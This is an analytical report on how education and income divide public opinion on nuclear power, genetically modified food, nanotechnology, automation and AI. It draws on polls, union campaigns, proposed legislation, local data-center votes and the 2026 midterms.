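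Less educated people also tended to change their minds more after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, though the pattern was uneven. Between 1978 and 1979, opposition to nuclear power rose by 15 to 20 points among people who had not gone beyond high school, 18 points among college graduates without further training, and 8 points among those with graduate training. Rankin et al. suggest that more educated people may have held their views more firmly. *Nuclear reactions*, a review of polls from after the accident, concluded that most demographic factors except gender had only a modest influence on attitudes.

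The education gap did not disappear as the accident receded. The National Science Board's *Public assessment of the danger of nuclear power stations to the environment* (2020) gives answers by education from five surveys. Combining its education levels in proportion to their number of respondents gives these shares who thought nuclear power stations were extremely or very dangerous:

| Year | Graduates | Non-graduates | Education gap (points) |
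|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 29% | 44% | −15 |
| 1994 | 38% | 42% | −4 |
| 2010 | 33% | 50% | −16 |
| 2016 | 49% | 58% | −9 |
| 2018 | 39% | 63% | −25 |

Graduates were less alarmed than non-graduates every time, although the gap varied a lot. The 2018 survey included only about 235 graduates, so its margin of error on the gap was roughly 9 points. "Don't know" answers cannot explain that gap, because only about 2% of non-graduates gave one.

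In 2018, views of nuclear power differed by income almost entirely between the richest quarter of families and everyone else. In the top quarter, 43% thought nuclear power stations were extremely or very dangerous, compared with 62% to 64% in the other three. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll found a similar pattern in views of AI.

Income now divides Americans more than education does on nuclear power. In a March poll, Gallup (2026) asked whether the country should put more emphasis on producing it. Among graduates, 48% said yes, compared with 43% of people with a high-school education or less. By income, 58% of people in households earning $100,000 or more said yes, compared with 35% in those earning under $50,000. When Gallup asked about building a plant in the respondent's own area, the education gap almost vanished (47% of graduates and 45% of the least educated group were in favor), but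 the income gap was still 14 points. The gap between men and women was larger than either the education or income gap, with 61% of men and 31% of women wanting more emphasis on nuclear power.

### Scientific knowledge and modified food

If graduates favored nuclear power because they understood it better, people who know more science should favor other technologies too, as the knowledge-deficit model predicts. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues tested this prediction in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), using 193 national surveys from 40 countries from 1989 to 2004.

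The surveys contained short true-or-false quizzes on science. One item stated that ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes while genetically modified ones do. In each survey, the researchers estimated how strongly quiz scores predicted favorable attitudes among people of the same age, gender and education. They pooled 499 of these estimates and found an average of 0.08, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in quiz scores went with a rise of 0.08 standard deviations in favorable attitudes.

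The relationship depended on the subject. The table gives estimates from the researchers' model for general science knowledge and for knowledge of biology and genetics.

| Attitude toward… | General scientific knowledge | Knowledge of biology and genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | No data |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
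| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The estimate of 0.22 for genetic medicine is imprecise and does not differ significantly from the 0.14 for science in general, but the low estimate for genetically modified food does. General knowledge made almost no difference to people's views of genetically modified food, though knowledge of genetics made a small difference.

Even the 0.14 would produce only a small class divide. If graduates scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than other people on a science quiz, their attitudes would be about 0.11 standard deviations more favorable (0.8 × 0.14), a gap of 4 or 5 percentage points when opinion is evenly split. The gap in perceived danger from nuclear power was usually larger, so something besides textbook knowledge probably contributed.

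The relationship between knowledge and favorable attitudes is small but widespread. Differences between countries accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in Allum and colleagues' estimates. Using a later survey, *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. Neither result shows that knowledge causes favorable attitudes.

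The near-zero figure for genetically modified food is indirect evidence that class divided people less over it than over nuclear power. It does not rule out an education gap, because the researchers compared people with the same education. Income or trust in food companies could also have divided the classes, even if knowledge did not.

Opinion of genetic modification also became more negative as fewer people were unsure. According to the National Science Board's *Public assessment of the danger of modifying genes of crops* (2018), the share of Americans who thought modifying crops' genes was extremely or very dangerous to the environment rose from 21% in 2000 to 43% in 2016. Over the same period, "don't know" answers fell from 22% to 4%, and the share who saw little or no danger fell from 25% to 18%. As with nuclear power, men and women differed widely. In 2016, 30% of men thought modification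 was extremely or very dangerous, which implies more than half of women did.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was so unfamiliar in the 2000s that researchers could study opinions as they formed. Kahan and Rejeski (2009) describe three sets of experiments in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*. In the first, about 80% of some 1,800 Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits.

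People who said they were familiar with nanotechnology tended to like it more, so some observers expected support to grow as more people heard of it. Kahan and colleagues tested this idea in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) by giving some participants balanced information about risks and benefits and giving others none.

Information about nanotechnology affected people differently depending on their values. Compared with similar people who had read nothing, participants with individualistic and hierarchical values, who tend to admire commerce and distrust restrictions on it, were more likely to see mainly benefits. Those with egalitarian and communitarian values, who tend to blame industry for inequality, were more likely to see mainly risks. Familiarity with nanotechnology was also strongly associated with individualistic and hierarchical values. People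 familiar with nanotechnology may therefore have liked it because of values they already held rather than what they had learned.

Class played no part in these results, and graduates and non-graduates can hold either set of values. But the experiment suggests that information might fail to close an education gap because it could push people with the same schooling apart.

In the second set of experiments, the researchers attributed arguments to fictional experts. Participants tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever position that expert took. When experts with each set of values appeared on both sides, the views of participants with different values moved closer together. In the third set, emphasizing nanotechnology's use in consumer goods widened the divide, while emphasizing its use in monitoring pollution reversed it.

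Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology could cause lasting political conflict, as nuclear power and genetically modified food had. The technology never became a major public controversy, so any class divide over it was never tested.

### Automation and industrial robots

Automation divided people by class more clearly, probably because some of them could lose their jobs to it. *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter on a 2018 American survey, also collects results from earlier polls:

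| Answer | Better-off group | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Automation has helped American workers | 38% of people with postgraduate education | 19% of non-graduates |
| Technology has increased my opportunities to advance at work | 53% of graduates | 32% of people with no college education |
| I am likely to lose my job to automation | 8% of people earning over $100,000 | 19% of people earning under $50,000 |
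| Negative view of robots and AI (European Union) | 27% of people who almost never or never struggle to pay bills | 40% of people who struggle most of the time |

In the European Union, education divided people more over whether robots and AI steal jobs in general than over whether a robot could do their own job. *Digital divide, skills and perceptions on digitalisation in the European Union* reports that 87.5% of people with little education feared that robots and AI steal jobs, over 20 points more than among graduates. In the same group, 48% thought a robot could do their own job, compared with 45% of graduates.

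These divisions may have affected elections. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether Donald Trump gained more votes in 2016 in places where industry had installed more robots. They had no local counts of robots, so they estimated each area's exposure as

sum over industries of (share of local workers in the industry in 2011 × national rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry, 2011–2015).

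An area with many car workers scores high on exposure to robots because car factories installed many of them. But it may also have lost work to China, or have an older and less educated population. Frey and colleagues tried to separate the effect of robots from these other causes in three ways. They adjusted for local characteristics, including unemployment, age, race, education, the size of the manufacturing sector, routine jobs and competition from Chinese imports. They compared areas within the same state. They also used the industries each area had in 1980 instead of 2011, because recent local troubles could not have affected the earlier mix.

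The table shows the extra swing to the Republicans since 2012 in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure, compared with one at the 25th.

| Method | Extra swing (points) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.3 |
| Adjusted for local characteristics | 0.8 |
| Also comparing only within states | 0.4 |
| Also using the industries of 1980 | 0.9 |
| Also using robot adoption in Europe instead of the United States | 4.5 (not significant) |

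The reasoning behind the last method is sound, because European factories' decisions should not depend on conditions in Michigan. But with all the adjustments, it predicted American exposure too poorly to be of much use. The other estimates all point in the same direction but are small.

Frey and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if exposure to robots had not increased. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a small effect could have changed the result, but so could many other factors. The study also compares places rather than individuals, so it cannot show that the workers displaced by robots were the ones who switched to Trump.

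Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A voter's current job would be a misleading measure of exposure, because robots may have already changed it. Someone who would once have worked in a car plant may now deliver food, and would seem safe from factory robots. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs a person of that kind would probably have had before robots spread. In simplified form, their measure is

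exposure = (sum over occupations of probability of having the job × how easily machines could do it) × pace of robot adoption in the country that year.

The probabilities depend on age, gender, education and region. Suppose a man with little schooling in a car-making region would have had a 40% chance of a factory job that scores 0.9 for automation and a 60% chance of a job that scores 0.3. The first part of his exposure is 0.54 (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3). For a similar man in a region with few factories, where the chance of a factory job is 10%, it is 0.36. If the two men vote differently, education alone cannot explain it, though other differences between their regions might.

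In an earlier version, *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) predicted robot adoption in each country from the pace of adoption in other countries. This helps remove the influence of domestic events, such as a recession or a change of government, that could affect both factory investment and votes.

More exposed voters were more likely to support radical-right parties. Bocconi University, where the researchers work, puts the difference between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure at 3.5 points, which is large because these parties averaged only about 5% support. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for opposition to immigration, fear of losing social status, traditional values and the effects of globalization.

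The 2019 study found no gain for left-wing parties, even though workers at risk from automation tend to favor redistribution. Anelli and colleagues suggest this was because promises of redistribution had become less believable, unions had weakened, and radical-right parties promised broad protection. According to the Institute for the Future of Work, which summarizes related research, radical-right parties appeal mainly to people who fear a decline, while people already in hardship are more likely to lose interest in politics.

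### Who led the opposition?

People who organized against new technologies were often more educated than those who merely disliked them. Scientists and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started the Union of Concerned Scientists, a prominent critic of American reactor safety in the 1970s. Jeremy Rifkin, who sued in the 1980s to stop field tests of genetically modified bacteria, had degrees in economics and international affairs. The main call for a moratorium on nanomaterials came from the ETC Group, a small Canadian research and campaigning organization.

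A movement can have mostly educated activists even if educated people are no more opposed than anyone else. In the late 1970s, about a third of both graduates and non-graduates opposed new nuclear plants, and graduates were about 17% of adults. They were therefore about 17% of opponents too. If an opponent with a degree was five times as likely to become an activist as one without, graduates would have made up half of the activists:

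(0.17 × 5) / (0.17 × 5 + 0.83 × 1) = 51%.

A difference of that size is plausible because campaigning takes free time, confidence and useful contacts, which are all more common among graduates.

Educated people may also be more divided. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, argues in *Nuclear Cognition* that political elites split over the technology first and the public followed, and that people who were more educated and politically engaged were more divided. If so, many of the strongest supporters and opponents would have been graduates.

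Opposition to automation was different, because the workers under threat often led it. The Luddites smashed textile machines in England between 1811 and 1813 because they feared losing their work. Their fear had some basis. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% but real wages by only 14%, according to figures that Frey and colleagues cite, and the incomes of hand-loom weavers collapsed. The educated critics of nuclear power had no comparable stake, since few of them worked in an industry that it would replace.

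### How well does AI fit the older pattern?

In 2018, American opinion on AI looked much like earlier opinion on nuclear power and automation. In a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford, 41% of adults supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. *General attitudes toward AI* reports that support was 57% among graduates and 29% among people with a high-school education or less. Support was 59% in households earning more than $100,000 and 33% in those earning less than $30,000. A degree and a high income each predicted more support after adjusting for the other and for age, gender, party and other characteristics.

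Several findings from 2026 still fit this pattern. Graduates are more excited about AI than non-graduates, and the richest households are the most optimistic. Researchers have led the warnings about human extinction, but graduates in general are more likely than other adults to be unconcerned about it. Similarly, scientists led the criticism of nuclear reactors, while most graduates with an opinion supported the reactors.

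Fears about jobs fit this pattern less well. Less educated Europeans were far more likely than graduates to think that robots and AI steal jobs, but Americans' fears about AI and jobs now differ little by education. This may be because AI can also do office work, which makes the robot studies a doubtful guide to how AI will affect elections. The workers most exposed to robots were mainly manual workers without degrees, and nobody knows whether accountants who lose their jobs would turn to the same parties.

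Graduates are optimistic about AI, but they are also more likely than non-graduates to be at least somewhat concerned about it and to think the government does too little to regulate it. The 2018 survey does not show whether this is new, because its question on support for AI did not measure concern or demand for regulation separately.

The class divide has been more stable than the divides by party and age. In 2018, Democrats and younger people were more supportive of developing AI than Republicans and older people. By 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, and adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to expect AI to be bad for society.

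After Three Mile Island, opposition to nuclear power rose most among people with less schooling, who had not been especially opposed in 1978. Pessimism about AI, by contrast, has recently grown most in households earning $100,000 to $200,000 and hardly at all in the poorest households, which were already pessimistic.

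## Is there a working-class constituency for AI regulation?

Most Americans without a degree or on low incomes want AI regulated, but so do most richer and more educated Americans. Unions have won protection from AI and automation for some occupations. But few voters of any class treat AI as their most important issue.

Supporting AI regulation in a poll is different from campaigning for it through a union or choosing a candidate because of it. A cashier may want stricter rules for AI but belong to no union and vote based on grocery prices.

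### Who the supporters are

Graduates are somewhat more likely than non-graduates to think the government does too little to regulate AI (80% and 71% in the March Quinnipiac University Poll). But if graduates are 40% of adults, non-graduates still make up this share of the people who hold that view:

(0.6 × 71) / (0.6 × 71 + 0.4 × 80) = 57%.

Most people who want more regulation therefore have no degree, but only because most adults have none.

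In the same poll, manual and low-paid workers were slightly less opposed than others to having an AI program as their supervisor. Rules about AI at work might still appeal more to these workers, since software already assigns tasks in many warehouses and delivery firms.

| Group | Unwilling to have an AI supervisor | Willing |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 84% | 12% |
| Non-graduates | 79% | 16% |
| White-collar workers | 88% | 11% |
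| Blue-collar workers | 81% | 16% |
| Income under $50,000 | 75% | 20% |
| Income over $200,000 | 85% | 13% |

Chance could explain most of these gaps, but none suggests that the objection is mainly working-class. Support for protecting jobs doesn't seem limited to manual work either. In the poll that Jain reported, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, and the two exceptions were manufacturing and software engineering.

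The best evidence of a distinctive working-class view is still AIPI's finding that non-graduates were more willing than graduates to ban advanced AI, although most non-graduates preferred guardrails to a ban.

### What unions have done

Most union action on AI and automation concerns particular occupations. The Teamsters, whose members include many truck drivers, campaigned in 2023 for a California bill that would have required a trained human in heavy self-driving trucks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that existing law already let the state regulate such trucks. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver named job losses, including his own, as his main concern about AI, and imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

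Dockworkers had more success through a strike. In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work for three days at ports on the East and Gulf coasts over pay and automation. In February 2025 they ratified a six-year contract that included protections against automation.

The performers' union SAG-AFTRA struck against film and television studios for 118 days in 2023. The resulting contract requires studios to get performers' consent before making digital replicas of them, and to pay for using the replicas. Video-game performers began a separate strike in July 2024, mainly over AI, and approved a contract a year later.

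The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, has sought AI rules that would protect all workers. In October 2025 it published principles for AI that call for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and a say for workers in how employers adopt it. That year its California affiliate sponsored the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. Newsom vetoed that bill too, calling its restrictions too broad.

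Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and many members are teachers, nurses or civil servants with degrees. So unions cannot speak for the working class as a whole, whether that term means people without degrees or people in manual jobs.

Unions also disagree about data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Construction unions generally support them because the projects employ electricians, pipefitters and other members. Jobs are also the main attraction for the minority of the public who want a data center nearby, 77% of whom gave job creation as a reason in Quinnipiac's March poll. Many construction unions belong to the AFL-CIO, as SAG-AFTRA does, so the federation represents some workers who fear AI and others who build its infrastructure.

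### Populists on the left and right

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, presents AI as a conflict between workers and billionaires. In October 2025 his committee staff published a report estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The estimate is weak evidence because the staff used ChatGPT to judge which jobs were at risk. Sanders proposed a tax on companies that replace workers with machines and a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. In December 2025 he called for a moratorium on new data centers.

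The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw both AI that far surpasses humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and critics object that it could criminalize AI that people already use.

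Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has worked with Democrats on narrower bills. In September 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a federal evaluation program before release. That November, he and Mark Warner introduced another that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI.

In 2025, Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, opposed efforts in Congress to block state AI laws. That October he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

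Other candidates have used similar arguments against data centers. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) quotes an ad by Paige Cognetti, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, which said that big companies had come before, "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess to clean up".

Such arguments can also appeal to people outside the working class, since graduates are especially likely to think AI developers do not represent them.

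### The case against restrictions

One objection is that slowing AI would make everyone poorer. Suppose AI would raise productivity growth from 1.5% to 2% a year. A ban that prevented this for ten years would leave output about 5% lower than it would be without the ban (1.02¹⁰ / 1.015¹⁰ = 1.05). Poorer people would lose too if the ban kept prices higher or delayed medical treatments. Fewer data centers would also mean less construction work.

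That calculation doesn't account for who would receive the extra output. A dockworker who loses a well-paid job could be worse off even if average incomes rise by 5%. The better objection to protecting particular jobs is that the government could compensate displaced workers and still let productivity grow, though workers may doubt that they would be compensated.

Trump has also objected that China would move ahead, and Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that some in the industry make the same argument against new rules. The argument is stronger against a ban by one country than against safety tests that cause short delays. The public seems to give it less weight than protecting workers. In the AP-NORC poll that Fortune describes, about eight in ten adults said protecting workers was a very important goal for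 the government's AI policy, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China.

Rules on layoffs would also be hard to enforce. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, suggested such rules at an event after the election, but acknowledged that it is hard to tell when automation caused a job loss. A company that introduces AI while its sales are falling could blame its layoffs on either.

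### Data centers as the local test

Data centers give people something concrete to support or oppose. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), released in September, found that 65% of adults opposed building one in their community and 11% supported it. Three other sources show how the answers vary: Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), and a POLITICO poll described in Draeger's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

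| Poll | Oppose | Support | Neither or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO, reported in February | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 65% | 24% | 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| Emerson College Polling, July | 63% | 27% | 10% |
| UMass Poll, August | 65% | 11% | 24% |

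Some of the differences between polls come from the answer choices. Annenberg's spring survey and Quinnipiac's March poll found similar support, but Annenberg offered a middle option and so recorded less opposition. The rise in opposition over the following months seems real, because Annenberg found a 12-point increase and Emerson a 21-point increase since December 2025.

Electricity prices matter to people when pollsters mention them, but few raise the issue themselves. In the POLITICO poll, support for a local data center fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 to the monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% of opponents agreed that electricity costs were a reason for their opposition, 64% agreed that water use was, and 41% noise. When the UMass pollsters asked people to explain their views in their own words, only 10% mentioned bills and costs, fewer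 than mentioned the environment (28%), land use and local disruption (15%), or distrust of AI and the industry (13%).

Higher bills would take the largest share of income from poor households. An extra $50 a month, or $600 a year, is 1.5% of a $40,000 income but 0.24% of a $250,000 one. This could help explain the results by income in Quinnipiac's poll.

| Local AI data center, March 2026 | Oppose | Support |
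|---|---|---|
| Income under $50,000 | 66% | 21% |
| $50,000–$100,000 | 68% | 26% |
| $100,000–$200,000 | 69% | 24% |
| Over $200,000 | 56% | 41% |
| Graduates | 67% | 24% |
| Non-graduates | 64% | 24% |

The richest group was much more supportive than the rest, as it was of AI in general, but most of that group was still opposed. The bill explanation is incomplete, because households earning $100,000 to $200,000 were as opposed as those earning under $50,000.

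In Emerson's July poll, 79% of voters with postgraduate degrees and 72% of those with college degrees opposed data centers, compared with 37% of those with a high-school education. Quinnipiac found a gap of only 3 points, partly because it counts people with some college as non-graduates. Timing does not explain the difference, since Emerson had already found a gap of about 20 points in December. Neither poll suggests that less educated people lead the opposition.

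Opposing a data center is also different from wanting AI regulated. While opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about two-thirds. Heavy AI users were less negative about AI's effect on the country than people who never used it, but similar shares of the two groups opposed a local data center (60% and 64%). The UMass pollsters likewise concluded that most people's objections were about local effects, not AI itself.

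Many opponents might accept data centers under stricter rules. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a July survey of 2,202 registered voters for an advocacy group, offered respondents three views. 14% thought communities should simply support construction, 29% thought communities should limit it, and 42% saw benefits but wanted companies to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules to protect residents.

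Supporters of data centers hope that information will change minds. When the Rainey Center told voters that modern data centers recycle water, 37% became more supportive and 6% became less supportive, though these voters heard only one side. Republican pollster Brent Buchanan had less success in focus groups, where some participants called data centers "soulless" buildings and were unmoved when told that services such as GPS and Netflix depend on them.

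### Did AI decide votes in November?

Estimates of how much AI mattered in the November 2026 midterms range from almost nothing to a great deal, mainly because pollsters asked different questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released in late September, has the highest figure, with 71% of voters preferring candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters.

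These questions did not make people choose between AI and other issues. A voter can have several major factors, and can prefer a candidate's position on AI but vote for the opponent because of prices. When pollsters did make people choose, AI came near the bottom:

- 6% of registered voters named AI as one of their top two issues in the May–June poll that Jain reported.
- 3% of voters called AI data centers the country's most important issue in an NBC News poll, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).
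- 1% said AI had driven their vote in post-election polling by Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, as reported by Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

It is unclear whether this small group is mostly graduates or working-class people. The poll Jain reported was large enough to detect a gap such as one between 8% of graduates and 5% of non-graduates, but The Argument publishes the full crosstabs only for paying subscribers.

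Reason argues that low rankings understate the importance of data centers, because some voters who named the cost of living were angry partly about electricity prices. That is plausible, but those voters might have been just as angry about prices without any data centers.

When data centers were on the ballot, the side opposed to them won 40 of 41 local contests, according to Mills. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. But the places that held these votes were not typical of the country, because people seldom organize a vote on data centers unless there is already a dispute.

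It is harder to tell whether the issue helped Democrats win Congress. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), four survey researchers argue that Republicans' links to an unpopular industry may have hurt them. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports on an exit poll, publicized by the advocacy group Climate Power, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters.

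A Democratic lead among people who oppose data centers does not show that the issue won their votes. In the UMass poll, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were opposed. In an electorate with equal numbers of each, all voting for their own party, 59% of opponents would vote Democratic (76 / (76 + 52)) even if the issue changed nobody's mind. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a local data center and still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

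Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads also tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason. This suggests that the issue no longer set them apart because Republican candidates had turned against data centers too. Alternatively, Democrats may have used the message more often in districts that were already difficult for them.

If AI had been a strong working-class voting issue, Democrats should have gained much more among non-graduates than among graduates. Hopkins (2026), in *Democrats Did Better With Non-College White Voters in 2026*, compares the party's share of the vote with 2024:

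| Voters | Democratic gain, 2024–2026 (points) |
|---|---|
| White non-graduates | +7 |
| White graduates | +5 |
| Non-white non-graduates | +13 |
| Non-white graduates | +9 |

Democrats gained slightly more among non-graduates, but they gained with every group. Discontent with the economy could easily explain the small differences, so the results give little reason to think AI moved working-class voters in particular.

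People at both ends of the education scale expressed anxiety about AI during the campaign. At the event Mills covered, Mamo said young union members in Michigan were afraid of going into debt to learn a trade, only for AI to take the work. Persily had heard much the same from Stanford students, including skilled programmers. A candidate who promised to protect new workers from AI could appeal to both groups, but would first have to persuade them to base their votes on the issue.
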